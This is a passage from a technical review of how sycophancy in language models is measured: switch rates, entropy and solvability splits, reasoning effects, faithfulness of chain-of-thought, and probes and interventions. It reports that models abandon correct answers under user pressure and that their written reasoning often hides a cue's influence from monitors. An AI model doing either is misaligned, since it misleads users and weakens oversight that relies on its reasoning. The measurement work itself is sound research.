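The choice of norm can matter more than the choice of model. If the user deserves as much weight as a third party, the excess on the log-odds scale is 0.075 for GPT-4o mini and 0.069 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The excesses rise to 0.398 and 0.152 if neither the user nor the third party deserves any weight.

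The colour experiment has the least disputable norm, but it measures only the part of deference that depends on the label. It can't show whether seven unlabelled peers received too much weight. Stated success rates could measure deference more fully, because they determine how much weight a source deserves on any question with known options. The experimenter would also have to measure how sure the model was before it saw the cue, and check how often answers at that confidence were right.

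## Separating what the model knows from what it cannot work out

Two models can have the same switch rate for very different reasons. One may give up answers it knows, while the other follows the user only on questions it can't work out. If neutral runs show which questions a model knows, an experimenter can split the rate in two:

switch rate = (share of questions known × switch rate on those) + (share not known × switch rate on those)

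Suppose a model knows the answers to 80 percent of questions. It switches its answer on 5 percent of the questions it knows and on half of the rest. Its overall switch rate is 4 + 10 = 14 percent, and most of those switches are on questions it did not know. A model that knew every answer and switched on 14 percent of the questions would have the same rate.

A measure taken before the model sees the cue can predict whether the model knows the answer to a question, without being affected by the cue. It can also be used to test the processing trees. In the reason-first tree, a model never follows a cue on a question it has worked out, so the switch rate on known questions should be zero. In the follow-first tree with a constant λ, the switch rate should be the same for known and unknown questions. Researchers have used two signs of knowledge: that a model always gives the same answer, and that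 it usually gives the right one.

### Certainty measured by repetition

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured consistency with a framework called MUSE, short for "Measuring Uncertainty in Sycophancy Evaluation". They used multiple-choice questions on medical diagnosis, medical treatment, economics and business. Six open models answered each question 100 times at a temperature of 1, and GPT-5.4 answered a smaller set 50 times each. The uncertainty of a model on a question is the *entropy* of its answers:

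H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of samples that give option a. Entropy is zero if every sample gives the same answer, 0.47 bits if the samples split 90 to 10 between two options, and 2 bits if they spread evenly over four.

To test for switching, Guo and colleagues had the model choose among four options, one of which was right. They then presented a fifth option, always wrong and not among the original four, and asked the model to choose between it and its first answer. These are the switch rates on economics questions:

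| Model | All questions (%) | Zero entropy (%) | Positive entropy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.9 | 7.0 | 77.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 22.7 | 20.0 | 60.6 |
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 19.8 | 13.5 | 40.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.4 | 11.8 | 29.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.1 | 5.5 | 21.9 |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 8.3 | 7.4 | 21.4 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 7.8 | 5.6 | 12.4 |

Every model switched more when it was uncertain, which is evidence against a constant λ. The difference was largest in economics. On diagnosis questions, the seven models switched an average of 29.0 percent of the time at zero entropy and 39.6 percent above it, though Granite's two rates were almost identical.

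About two thirds of Llama's switches occurred on questions where all its samples had agreed. Its two switch rates alone suggest that nearly all of its switching came from uncertainty, but for them to average 9.9 percent, only about 4 percent of questions can have had positive entropy.

Huang and Zhang found something similar with moral stories. In the three models most affected by a stated opinion, about half of the total effect came from stories on which all 21 neutral draws had agreed. In one such story, the narrator poured water on an open wound to clean it. Claude Sonnet 5 found this acceptable in all 21 neutral draws, then reversed its verdict when the user expressed the opposite opinion fairly confidently.

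### What zero entropy leaves open

Guo and colleagues call switches at zero entropy "pure sycophancy" and attribute them to the training that makes models helpful assistants. They tested only models that had been through this training, so they could not check whether it causes the switches. Yao and colleagues had found that base models, which have not had this training, already defer to claims in the prompt. The label "pure sycophancy" is also doubtful, because a model that always gives the same answer may not know the right one.

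Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeats in all 15 samples. On a set of science questions, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. Entropy does not help find repeated errors. Given one right answer and one repeated error from Llama 3.1 8B, a version of entropy based on meaning picked out the error 46 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 88 percent for errors that varied. A second model helps more, because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B repeated one.

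Reasoning before answering also changes how to interpret agreement among a model's answers. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of Qwen3 on five sets of problems, with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger model on GPQA-Diamond, the chance of a match rose from 61 to 74 percent. Reasoning also made wrong answers rarer, so unanimous answers may not have become less reliable overall. But an entropy threshold chosen with reasoning off may not suit the same model with reasoning on.

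Even a model that is certain can have good reason to update. In one version of MUSE, the prompt said that the attending physician had reviewed the question and suggested the new option. Suppose a model's unanimous answers are right 60 percent of the time, the physician is right 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the physician is six times as likely to be right as the model (0.9 × 0.4 against 0.6 × 0.1). The models had no way of knowing that the suggestions in MUSE were always wrong.

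The main MUSE results have a different problem, because nobody in the prompt favoured the new option. The prompt contained only "Consider this alternative option" and an instruction to re-evaluate the question. A model might treat this as a hint, but it is closer to a neutral mention than a cue. Switching generally increased when the user endorsed the new option ("I believe the correct answer is") or attributed it to an expert.

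The model could also have switched to the new option because it already favoured that answer. Guo and colleagues built the questions from ten-option originals, and in one condition they initially withheld the wrong option the model had chosen most often in the ten-option version. On any question the model usually got wrong, it would have chosen that option had it been available, so switching to it later would be an independent answer. They found more switching in this condition, both at zero entropy and above it, but part of the increase may have nothing to do with deference. A neutral run with all five options would show how much.

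### Judging whether the model can solve the question

Yang and colleagues instead judged what a model knew by whether it usually got the answer right. They tested eight models, with reasoning switched off, on 200 items, each under 13 pressure conditions. In every conversation, the user pushed an answer three times. One condition used plain repetition, eight added a fallacy such as a false dilemma, and four added an emotional framing. The wording made little difference. Models ended up giving the pushed answer in 15.0 percent of conversations with plain repetition, 12.9 percent with fallacies and 13.2 percent with emotional framings.

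The difficulty of refuting the user mattered much more. Some items were logic puzzles with clues about who lives in which house. A program calculated the smallest number of clues needed to rule out the answer the user pushed. "Shallow" questions needed one clue, and "deep" questions about the same puzzles needed 4, 8, 12 or 16. Models conceded in 6.4 percent of shallow conversations and 29.7 percent of deep ones.

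Every conversation in all 13 conditions began with the same neutral question, so each model answered each puzzle 13 times before any pressure. Yang and colleagues classified each conversation by the model's first answers to the same puzzle in the other 12. They called the puzzle solvable for that model if at least 80 percent of those answers were right and unsolvable if at most 20 percent were, and they left out the rest. The table includes the omitted group, whose counts are their totals for deep puzzles minus their solvable and unsolvable counts.

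| Deep puzzles | Conversations | Concessions | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable | 310 | 11 | 3.5 |
| In between | 411 | 184 | 44.8 |
| Unsolvable | 321 | 114 | 35.5 |
| All | 1,042 | 309 | 29.7 |

Models rarely gave up an answer they could reliably work out, and the 3.5 percent is close to the zero that the reason-first tree predicts. Yang and colleagues call concessions on solvable puzzles "flips" and those on unsolvable ones "deference", though both can be deference in the broader sense used here. They conclude that most concessions on hard items come from models that cannot solve them. That holds for 114 of the 125 concessions they classified, but they left 60 percent of the concessions unclassified.

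Models conceded most on the middle group of puzzles, those they could sometimes solve, which seems odd. The mix of models probably explains this, because the models that conceded most may have had more puzzles in that group. Claude Sonnet 5 by itself shows the expected order, conceding in 1 of 80 conversations on solvable puzzles, 15 of 47 on middle-group puzzles, and 13 of 24 on unsolvable ones. Some puzzles must also be in the middle group because of guessing. A model that guesses among five options will get more than two of twelve answers right 44 percent of the time, which is enough to put the puzzle in that group.

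Guessing may also inflate the 35.5 percent estimate. Yang and colleagues ran no conversations in which the user made neutral remarks instead of pushing an answer, so some apparent concessions may be new guesses that happened to match the user's answer. In about 16 percent of deep-puzzle conversations, models gave the target answer before the user had mentioned it. The rates above exclude those conversations. If models guessed again at the end and chose the target at that same rate, the two-class formula would estimate that they follow the user on about 24 percent of unsolvable puzzles. This correction is rough because a model that can see its earlier answer probably won't guess afresh.

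### Lucky answers

Many experiments treat one correct neutral answer as proof that the model knew it, and then count how many of these answers it abandons. Some of the answers are lucky guesses, however. If 20 percent of them are lucky, and models concede at the rates Yang and colleagues found, the apparent switch rate on "known" answers is

0.8 × 3.5% + 0.2 × 35.5% = 9.9%

This is nearly three times the true rate of 3.5 percent, although the model is no more willing to abandon what it knows.

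The calculation assumes that a lucky answer protects a model no better than a wrong one. Yang and colleagues tested this by also looking at whether the model's first answer in each conversation was right:

| First answer in the conversation | Puzzle usually solvable | Puzzle usually unsolvable |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 9 of 301 conceded (3.0%) | 27 of 70 (38.6%) |
| Wrong | 2 of 9 (22.2%) | 87 of 251 (34.7%) |

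On puzzles they usually could not solve, models conceded about as often when their first answer happened to be right as when it was wrong. These lucky answers made up 70 of the 371 right first answers in the table, or 19 percent. An experimenter who judged what models knew by their first answers alone would report that they abandoned 36 of 371 known answers, or 9.7 percent, very close to the figure in the calculation.

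The bias arises because the same answer both puts the question in the known group and serves as the baseline for counting a switch. The model would probably not repeat a lucky answer even if nobody objected, so choosing questions by that answer selects cases that are likely to change. The conditioned rates in Ravikiran and Vohra's audit rest on a single neutral answer per question, so they probably include some of this bias, especially on hard questions.

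Classifying each question from other runs avoids using the same answer both to classify the question and to score the model. A model guessing among five options has a 20 percent chance of getting one answer right, but only about a five-in-a-million chance of getting at least 10 of 12 right. Most of the gain comes from having many runs. When Yang and colleagues classified each puzzle using all 13 first answers, including the one from the conversation being scored, the two rates were almost unchanged, at 3.6 and 34.1 percent. With only one neutral run, the classification would depend entirely on the answer being scored.

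Two of the models also answered each question five more times with no pushback. None of these results contradicted the original classification. An experimenter who can't do repeated runs but knows the proportion of lucky answers from elsewhere can reverse the calculation: (9.9 − 0.2 × 35.5) ÷ 0.8 gives back 3.5 percent.

### Whether more reasoning reduces deference

If models follow the user because they can't solve the problem, helping them to solve it should reduce deference. Yang and colleagues tested this by running Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna again with reasoning at its maximum:

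| | Claude, reasoning off | Claude, maximum | Luna, reasoning off | Luna, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep puzzles solved at first (%) | 69.9 | 100 | 24.4 | 98.1 |
| Concessions on deep puzzles (%) | 19.2 | 0 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Concessions on personal choices (%) | 44.2 | 25.2 | 91.0 | 89.6 |

At maximum reasoning, neither model conceded in any of its conversations about puzzles or sets of equations (548 for Claude and 648 for Luna). Claude's improvement is smaller than it looks, because it ran out of space on some of the largest items and those conversations are missing. In the conversations available in both settings, its concession rate on deep puzzles fell by 7.8 percentage points.

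These results fit the split between solvable and unsolvable puzzles. Claude had conceded in only 1 of 80 conversations on puzzles it could already solve, so making every puzzle solvable should remove nearly all of its concessions. But with no unsolved puzzles left, the experiment can't show how either model would respond at maximum reasoning to a question it still could not solve. The results for personal choices, which have no correct answer, suggest that reasoning does not reliably reduce deference by itself.

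A model that cannot solve a problem may still be able to check someone else's solution. With reasoning off, Luna solved none of the systems of linear equations at first, yet it ended with the user's wrong solution in only 1.2 percent of conversations. It accepted that solution at some point in 27.6 percent, but usually took that back. Checking a proposed solution is much easier than solving the system because it requires only substituting the numbers into one equation. A model may therefore resist a wrong answer on a question that the solvability rule would class as unsolvable.

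Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, found a smaller effect of reasoning. They challenged Qwen3 32B eight times in a row on general-knowledge questions, either suggesting a wrong answer or just expressing doubt. The model gave up 30.1 percent of its right answers with reasoning off and 12.0 percent with it on. When the model first gave way, its written reasoning still reached the right answer in about half of cases with reasoning on and 13 percent with it off.

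Multiplying these figures separates the two kinds of failure. Switching reasoning on cut the share of answers lost without correct reasoning from about 26 to 6 percent, while the share lost despite correct reasoning went from about 4 to 6 percent. The 4 percent may be too low, since a model with reasoning off writes little that could contradict its answer. Still, the whole improvement came from cases where the model had failed to rederive the answer.

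In older models, step-by-step reasoning can reduce deference or increase it. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked six models either to answer directly or to reason first, and then added a user's wrong suggestion. Qwen2.5 7B gave up 38.3 percent of its right answers when answering directly and 8.2 percent when it reasoned, but for Claude 3.5 Sonnet the rate rose from 8.1 to 17.2 percent. With or without reasoning, all six models adopted the user's suggestion more often when their neutral answer had been wrong than when it had been right. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that even OpenAI's reasoning model o3 abandoned correct judgements for a user's false claims in 18 percent of trials.

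### A margin instead of two classes

Knowledge may be a matter of degree, in which case any division into known and unknown questions is partly arbitrary. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured how strongly a model favours the right answer over a particular wrong one:

margin = log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer)

A cue's push is the amount by which it reduces the margin, and the model's preferred answer changes if the push is larger than the original margin. If a model gives the right answer a 90 percent chance and the wrong one 10 percent, its margin is 2.2, so a push of 3 would change its answer. If the chances were 99 and 1 percent, the margin would be 4.6, and the same push would not change the answer. In a model that weighs evidence, the push is the logarithm of the cue's odds factor.

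For each of 56 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, De Marez and colleagues kept only the questions that the model had answered correctly at least once in 20 free-form attempts. That test is lenient, but most of the kept questions passed it easily. The median was 19 correct answers, and only 6.6 percent of the questions had just one.

The decomposition shows why the switch rate changes. De Marez and colleagues compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions. On the same items, the base models switched 23.3 percent of the time and the trained versions 16.3 percent. The trained versions' margins were larger by a median of 10.75, but cues moved both kinds of model by similar amounts relative to the spread of each model's own margins. Training therefore seems to have reduced switching mainly by strengthening the models' preference for the right answer.

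The benefit of training depended on the model's size and on the cue. Above about 7 billion parameters, the trained versions were usually more robust than the base models, but smaller trained versions were sometimes much less robust. When the prompt offered a bribe for the wrong answer, training increased the typical margin just as much but hardly changed the switch rate. Only items with margins close to the size of the cue's push can switch, and training prevented about as many of those switches as it caused.

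Margins can also explain why a model switches answers on questions where its entropy is zero. If a model had margins of 7 and 15 on two questions, 100 sampled answers to each would almost always be identical, so MUSE would rate the questions as equally certain. A push of 10 would change the first answer but not the second. An experimenter who can see the model's probabilities could detect the difference in margin before adding the cue, while one who sees only sampled answers would need thousands of neutral runs.

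## Reasoning text and internal activity as additional evidence

Repeated cued and neutral runs don't fully reveal which individual answers came from the cue. To identify those answers, an experimenter needs an indicator that varies from answer to answer. Researchers have looked for one in the reasoning a model writes before answering, the length of that reasoning, and the model's internal activity.

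### Correcting for an imperfect detector

Suppose a detector flags an answer as deferred if the written reasoning mentions the cue. Its *sensitivity* is the share of followed answers that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of independent answers that it leaves unflagged. The earlier formula for an imperfect medical test then corrects for both kinds of error, with sensitivity as a and 1 − specificity as b:

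true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the detector flags 20 percent of answers and its specificity is 0.95, the true share is 27 percent at a sensitivity of 0.6 and 60 percent at a sensitivity of 0.3. If false flags are more common and the specificity is 0.85, the estimate at a sensitivity of 0.6 falls to 11 percent.

Estimating the two error rates requires answers whose origin is known. Switched answers are the natural choice for measuring sensitivity, because the cue probably changed them.

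### How often written reasoning mentions the cue

Chua and Evans made this measurement in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* in early 2025. They added cues to exam questions and kept the cases where a model switched to the cued option. Another model then judged whether the written reasoning described the cue's influence, and merely repeating the cue did not count. When the cue was a Stanford professor's opinion, DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length, described that opinion's influence in 59 percent of switched answers, compared with 7 percent for DeepSeek's ordinary model. The table gives the percentages for three reasoning models of that time.

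| Cue | Qwen | Gemini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47 | 68 | 59 |
| A long argument for one option | 16 | 47 | 34 |
| A black square beside one option | 17 | 35 | 25 |
| An answer planted in the model's earlier reply | 10 | 0 | 6 |

When the user only asked "Are you sure?", the rates were near zero for every model.

These percentages slightly underestimate sensitivity, because models also switched 1 to 5 percent of their answers for reasons unrelated to the cue. A more serious problem is that the judge looked for signs that the model would have answered differently without the cue. The indicator therefore misses cases where the model followed the cue but would have given the same answer anyway, which neutral runs also miss. Counting any mention of the cue might catch some of these cases, but it would also flag answers where the model worked out the solution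 and then noticed that the professor agreed.

More recently, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models with 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, published in August. The models saw a cue about the user's leanings, then answered questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. The cue appeared either in the user's message or, in identical words, in the result of a tool call. It was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them. Gema and colleagues counted how many of the answers that matched the user's leanings came with reasoning that stated a decision to tailor the answer.

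All 15 models stated this decision less often when the cue came from a tool or when they had to infer the user's view. The difference between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 points for OLMo 3.1 32B.

Chance matches, rather than a difference in sensitivity, may explain part of this gap. Each scenario had one version for each side of the issue, so a model that ignored the cue but always took a side would match the cue half the time. Answers matched the cue in 43 to 58 percent of cases, depending on the condition. Gema and colleagues counted only cases where the model had taken no firm position without the cue, which should reduce chance matches but not eliminate them. When an answer matches by chance, the model hasn't decided to tailor it, so chance matches lower the reported rate most where models follow the cue least. OLMo, which had the largest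 gap, also had a low match rate for cues from tools.

The rate also depends on who is judging. Replacing the main judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, with GPT-5.6 Luna raised the estimate for every model.

Gema and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Luna score how far each transcript seemed tailored to the user. It scored a transcript that followed the cue higher than one that did not 71 to 73 percent of the time. Showing it the reasoning as well as the answer raised this rate by only 1 to 2 points for cues in user messages, and had no detectable effect for cues from tools. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o mini, gained 2 to 3 points from seeing the reasoning in every condition.

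### Why changing sensitivity breaks the correction

Suppose a model follows cues in user messages and tool results equally often, but its reasoning mentions the tool cues less often. Suppose also that specificity is 0.95 for both kinds of cue, and that the analyst has measured sensitivity only for cues in user messages.

| | User message | Tool result |
|---|---|---|
| True following share | 40% | 40% |
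| True sensitivity | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Flagged share | 27% | 11% |
| Estimate assuming a sensitivity of 0.6 | 40% | 11% |

The analyst would conclude that the model follows user messages almost four times as often as tool results. Measuring sensitivity separately for each channel would fix this, but it requires known cases from each. It would also be hard to apply when the user and a retrieved email favour the same answer.

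Sensitivity can also change within one channel. Gema and colleagues ran two GPT-OSS models at several levels of reasoning effort. At higher levels, the models more often stated a decision to tailor the answer, but their answers matched the cue about as often as at lower levels. An analyst who assumed sensitivity was fixed would wrongly report that more reasoning effort made these models more deferential.

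Asking for more disclosure doesn't reliably help. When models were instructed to attribute information to its source, the gap between channels in the rate of matches without a stated decision narrowed for seven models but widened for four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because such matches became more common for user messages.

### Length of reasoning

If copying a cued answer takes less work than finding one, a model's reasoning might be shorter when it follows the cue. Feng and colleagues compared the reasoning of three small open models with and without a cue, and found almost no difference in length, sentence structure or sentiment. But their averages for the cued condition included answers that did not follow the cue. If a fifth of the answers followed it and their reasoning was 30 percent shorter, the average length would fall by only 6 percent.

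The effort settings provide stronger evidence against using length. Raising GPT-OSS 120B from medium to high effort made its reasoning about six times as long but barely changed how often its answers matched the cue. A cue can also lengthen the reasoning by prompting the model to check its work. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 redid its arithmetic after an objection and usually kept the right answer.

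A statistical model of length would have to separate these influences. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) developed one in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, using the answers of more than 80 open models to maths problems. For language model i and question j:

log(length) = ωⱼ − φⱼτᵢ + random variation

Here ωⱼ is how much reasoning the question usually takes, τᵢ is the language model's "speed", and φⱼ is how much speed matters on that question. A second equation relates accuracy to ability. Xu and colleagues proved that the parameters are identified under their assumptions and found that language models with higher ability tended to write more.

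But speed and ability are traits of the language model, so they are the same for all its answers. Given these traits and the question, the statistical model treats length as unrelated to whether an answer is right. It also has no term for how the answer was produced. An analyst could add such a term to shift the length of followed answers, but would need evidence that the shift exists.

Reasoning length would be a weak indicator even if it shifted a lot. Suppose reasoning for followed answers were typically half as long, and one standard deviation of ordinary variation also halved or doubled the length. A cutoff midway between the two typical lengths on the log scale would classify 69 percent of each kind correctly. The correction would then divide by 0.38, turning an error of one percentage point in the flagged share into an error of 2.6 points in the estimate.

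### Probes and interventions

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces thousands of numbers called activations. A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a label from these numbers. Training a probe requires access to the model's activations, so most of this research uses small open models.

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B factual questions, then replied, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" They trained probes to distinguish cases where the model abandoned a right answer from cases where it kept one. In Gemma, a probe reached 99.6 percent accuracy on the residual stream, the running total of activations to which each layer adds its output.

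If the activity the probe detected caused the switches, pushing it in the opposite direction should have prevented them. The table shows the percentage of right answers that the models abandoned. Attention heads are the components that move information from one part of the text to another.

| Intervention | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 |
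| Probe direction, selected attention heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Random direction, attention heads | 45.1 | 42.7 |

The residual-stream probe was highly accurate but useless for changing Gemma's behaviour. Changing the attention heads worked better, especially in Llama, although a random change in Llama produced a reduction about a third as large. A probe can therefore predict a switch from activity that does little to cause it.

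In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) intervened more directly by copying the activations at one layer from a neutral run into a cued run of the same question. This reduced Llama 3.1 8B's agreement with users' wrong opinions by 36 percent, and copying in the other direction raised agreement in neutral runs to 47 percent. They also report effects in both directions for Qwen2.5 7B. In Llama, however, they used the last of 32 layers, where replacing the activations comes close to replacing the answer itself, so the result gives little evidence about how the opinion affected the answer.

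In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on questions that each model answered correctly alone but got wrong after a user's suggestion. In Llama, the suggestion began to affect the activations that determine the answer at about layer 12, but its answer was not fixed until layer 17. Switching off the small set of early attention heads that carried the suggestion removed most of the sycophantic answers and barely changed accuracy on questions asked without a suggestion. In the other two models, the suggestion was spread over more heads.

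Eight of the ten most influential heads were the same when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, so these heads were not just copying a letter from the prompt. This result supports the structural models' assumption that taking in someone's opinion is a separate step from finding an answer.

But Chen and colleagues included only questions where the model had switched. The heads might carry the opinion just as strongly when the model rejects it, and a probe trained on them would then detect only that the prompt contained an opinion. The heads might also carry opinions the model should follow, just as the weights Shapira and colleagues removed also affected responses to credible sources.

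In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń (2026) looked for the sentences in a model's reasoning that commit it to agreeing with the user. They tested four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on science questions that each model usually answered correctly. For each sentence, they had the model finish its reasoning 20 times from just before the sentence and 20 times from just after it. They called a sentence a "sycophantic anchor" if including it lowered the share of right answers by at least 50 percentage points.

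Probes distinguished these sentences from those that raised accuracy by at least as much. Their balanced accuracy, which gives both kinds of sentence equal weight, was 74 to 85 percent. The probe outperformed a text-only classifier by 15.2 points for the Llama-based model but trailed it by 8.7 points for Falcon. Duszenko and colleagues suggest rewriting the reasoning or altering activations at these sentences, but their results concern only detection.

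Labels based on repeated completions are more informative than a single switched answer. But they show only that the model became less likely to give the right answer, not that it moved to the user's answer, so a mistake unrelated to the user could produce the same label. The "anchor" sentences may also commit the model less firmly than their name suggests. Duszenko and colleagues found 1,462 of them in 509 conversations with the Llama-based model, nearly three per conversation. Accuracy can fall by 50 points only twice unless it recovers in between, so the model must often have moved back towards the right answer.

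They also report that agreement builds gradually, citing a rise in probe accuracy from 55–68 percent at the end of the prompt to 73–78 percent at the anchor. If so, a sharp division between following and reasoning would be a simplification. However, the average would also rise gradually if agreement appeared abruptly at different points in different conversations.

### Testing a class with a probe trained on switches

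A probe trained on switched answers can't validate a latent class that is defined by switching. Its accuracy shows that activations predict the label, which would be true even if the label mixed several processes or left out part of the class. In the first invented example, 30 of 100 answers followed the cue, but only 18 of them switched. A perfect probe for switching would have 100 percent accuracy against its own labels, but it would flag only those 18 answers and miss the other 12.

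The experimenter could instead train the probe only on answers that switched to the cue and answers that rejected it, then apply it to answers that matched the cue in both runs. The probe's flags would then be new information, but its error rates on those answers would be unknown. When a model would have given the suggested answer anyway, there may be no conflict to resolve, so the activity that marks a switch might be missing even if the model defers.

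An intervention is a better test because its result can show that the probe is wrong. If the probe has found answers that depend on the cue, switching off the heads that carry the opinion should change the flagged answers and leave the others alone. But this works only for switched answers. If a model would have answered 24 to the question about ribs anyway, removing the user's "24" from its internal activity leaves the answer at 24. The probability of 24 might fall, which would show that the cue contributed, but we still wouldn't know whether to count the answer as followed or independent.

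### One deferring class or several

Chen and colleagues also found that, for challenges that named no answer, only four of the ten most influential early heads were the same as for stated opinions. Some of the heads specific to challenges encoded the model's original right answer and apparently suppressed it. This fits the earlier finding that a model's response to opinions barely predicts its response to challenges. These results are a reason to analyse challenges separately, but they don't separate different kinds of answers that follow a cue.

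Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) argue in *Gotta Catch them all* that agreement comes in distinct modes. They instructed Gemma 2 9B to be warm, ingratiating or conflict-avoiding in 948 situations. Probes separated the three modes and a neutral condition perfectly from layer 14 onwards, while a language model that read only the replies identified the condition 57.8 percent of the time. But the labels came from the instructions, so a probe could succeed by recognising what the model had been told to do. Without those instructions, probes were still 96.7 percent accurate at identifying which mode a situation was designed to produce, though Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this could reflect differences in the text of the situations.

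Their interventions give less support for separate processes. Adding a mode's characteristic activity to a neutral run reproduced 98 percent of the behavioural shift for ingratiation, 86 percent for warmth and 40 percent for conflict avoidance. Removing that activity from a run already in the mode had less than 7 percent of the effect of wiping out the whole layer. The three modes also shared their strongest direction of activity.

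If there are several modes, their combined share is still meaningful but harder to estimate. Suppose written reasoning mentions the cue in 80 percent of answers produced by one mode and 20 percent of those produced by another. If the known cases contain equal numbers of each, the measured sensitivity is 0.5. In a new set of conversations where 90 percent of the followed answers come from the second mode, the true sensitivity is 0.26, so correcting with 0.5 will underestimate the combined share.

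A latent-class analysis has a similar problem, because indicators depend on each other within a class that mixes modes. If a second indicator had the same two rates, and the two were independent within each mode, both would appear in 34 percent of followed answers in the evenly mixed set. A model that treated those answers as a single class with independent indicators would predict 25 percent. Giving each mode its own class would remove this mismatch, but identifying three classes generally requires five yes-or-no indicators, while identifying two requires three.

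## Class models and experiments compared on real conversations and known cases

A chatbot company may have logs of millions of conversations in which users gave opinions. The model replied to each prompt only once, with the user's opinion already included, so the logs contain no neutral runs. A class model is most useful here because it could, in principle, use the logged replies alone to estimate how often the chatbot defers.

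### Agreement in conversation logs

Suppose a log contains yes-or-no questions on which users also gave their own answers. The users were right 70 percent of the time, and we know from elsewhere that the model alone is right 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 56 percent of questions (0.7 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 6 percent (0.3 × 0.2), so they would agree 62 percent of the time without any deference. If they actually agree 75 percent of the time, the two-class formula gives

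λ = (0.75 − 0.62) ÷ (1 − 0.62) = 34%

But people and models often make the same mistakes, because some questions are hard for both and models learn from text that contains common misconceptions. If their errors overlapped as much as possible, both would be right on 70 percent of questions and wrong on 20 percent, so they would agree 90 percent of the time without deference. They would agree 75 percent of the time without deference if both were wrong on 12.5 percent of questions instead of 6, so the same log also fits a λ of zero. At the other extreme, if they never erred on the same question, they would agree half the time without deference, and λ would be 50 percent. More conversations would not narrow this range.

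Even an answer key helps less than we might expect:

| Percentage | Independent errors, λ of 34% | Overlapping errors, λ of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Model agrees with the user | 75 | 75 |
| Model is right when the user is right | 87 | 89 |
| Model is right when the user is wrong | 53 | 58 |
| Model is right overall | 77 | 80 |

With Ravikiran and Vohra's audit, we could estimate an average λ by subtracting accuracy with a wrong cue from accuracy with a right one. Here the same subtraction gives 34 points in the first case and 31 in the second, although the second involved no deference. The method works only if an experimenter decides which cues are right. In a log, users and the model both tend to be right on easy questions, which can produce a gap without any deference. Overall accuracy differs between the two cases, but an error of one percentage point in measuring it would change the estimate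 of λ by 10 points.

In 1993 the economist Charles Manski described a more general version of this difficulty, which he called the *reflection problem*. People in a group may behave alike because they influence one another, because they respond to one another's characteristics, or because they were similar to begin with. He compared the researcher to someone who sees a person and their reflection move together and doesn't know which causes the other to move. In a log, the model may be deferring to the user's opinion, responding to signs that the user is a doctor or a beginner, or making a mistake it shares with the user. Logs have one advantage over Manski's groups because the user's opinion comes before the reply. In a long conversation, though, the user may have taken that opinion from one of the model's earlier replies.

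Some studies have no neutral run and use a fixed baseline instead. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) treats 50 percent agreement as neutral on opinion questions with two options. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) rates conversations from 1 (clear disagreement with the participant) to 9 (strong agreement) and counts ratings above 5 as sycophantic. Such baselines are reasonable if each side of an opinion question appears equally often. In the invented log, a 50 percent baseline would be wrong by 12 points with independent errors and by up to 40 with overlapping ones.

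A class model could combine three indicators from each reply: whether it matches the user's view, whether its reasoning mentions that view, and whether it contradicts what the language model said earlier. The indicators would have to be statistically independent within each class. A hard question can break this condition because it may make the language model more likely both to share the user's mistake and to discuss the user's view, even when it isn't deferring.

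### Rates reported for real and long conversations

The largest published count of sycophancy in real conversations uses an automatic classifier rather than a class model. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations and found about 38,000 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. The classifier checked these for signs such as excessive praise and unwillingness to disagree. It flagged 9 percent of them as sycophantic overall, 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality.

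These percentages depend on the classifier's error rates. If it caught 60 percent of sycophantic conversations and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the others, correcting for these errors would lower the overall figure from 9 to about 7 percent. If it wrongly flagged 9 percent of the others, the true figure could be zero. The classifier also only labeled replies as sycophantic or not, without testing whether the model would have replied differently to a user with another opinion.

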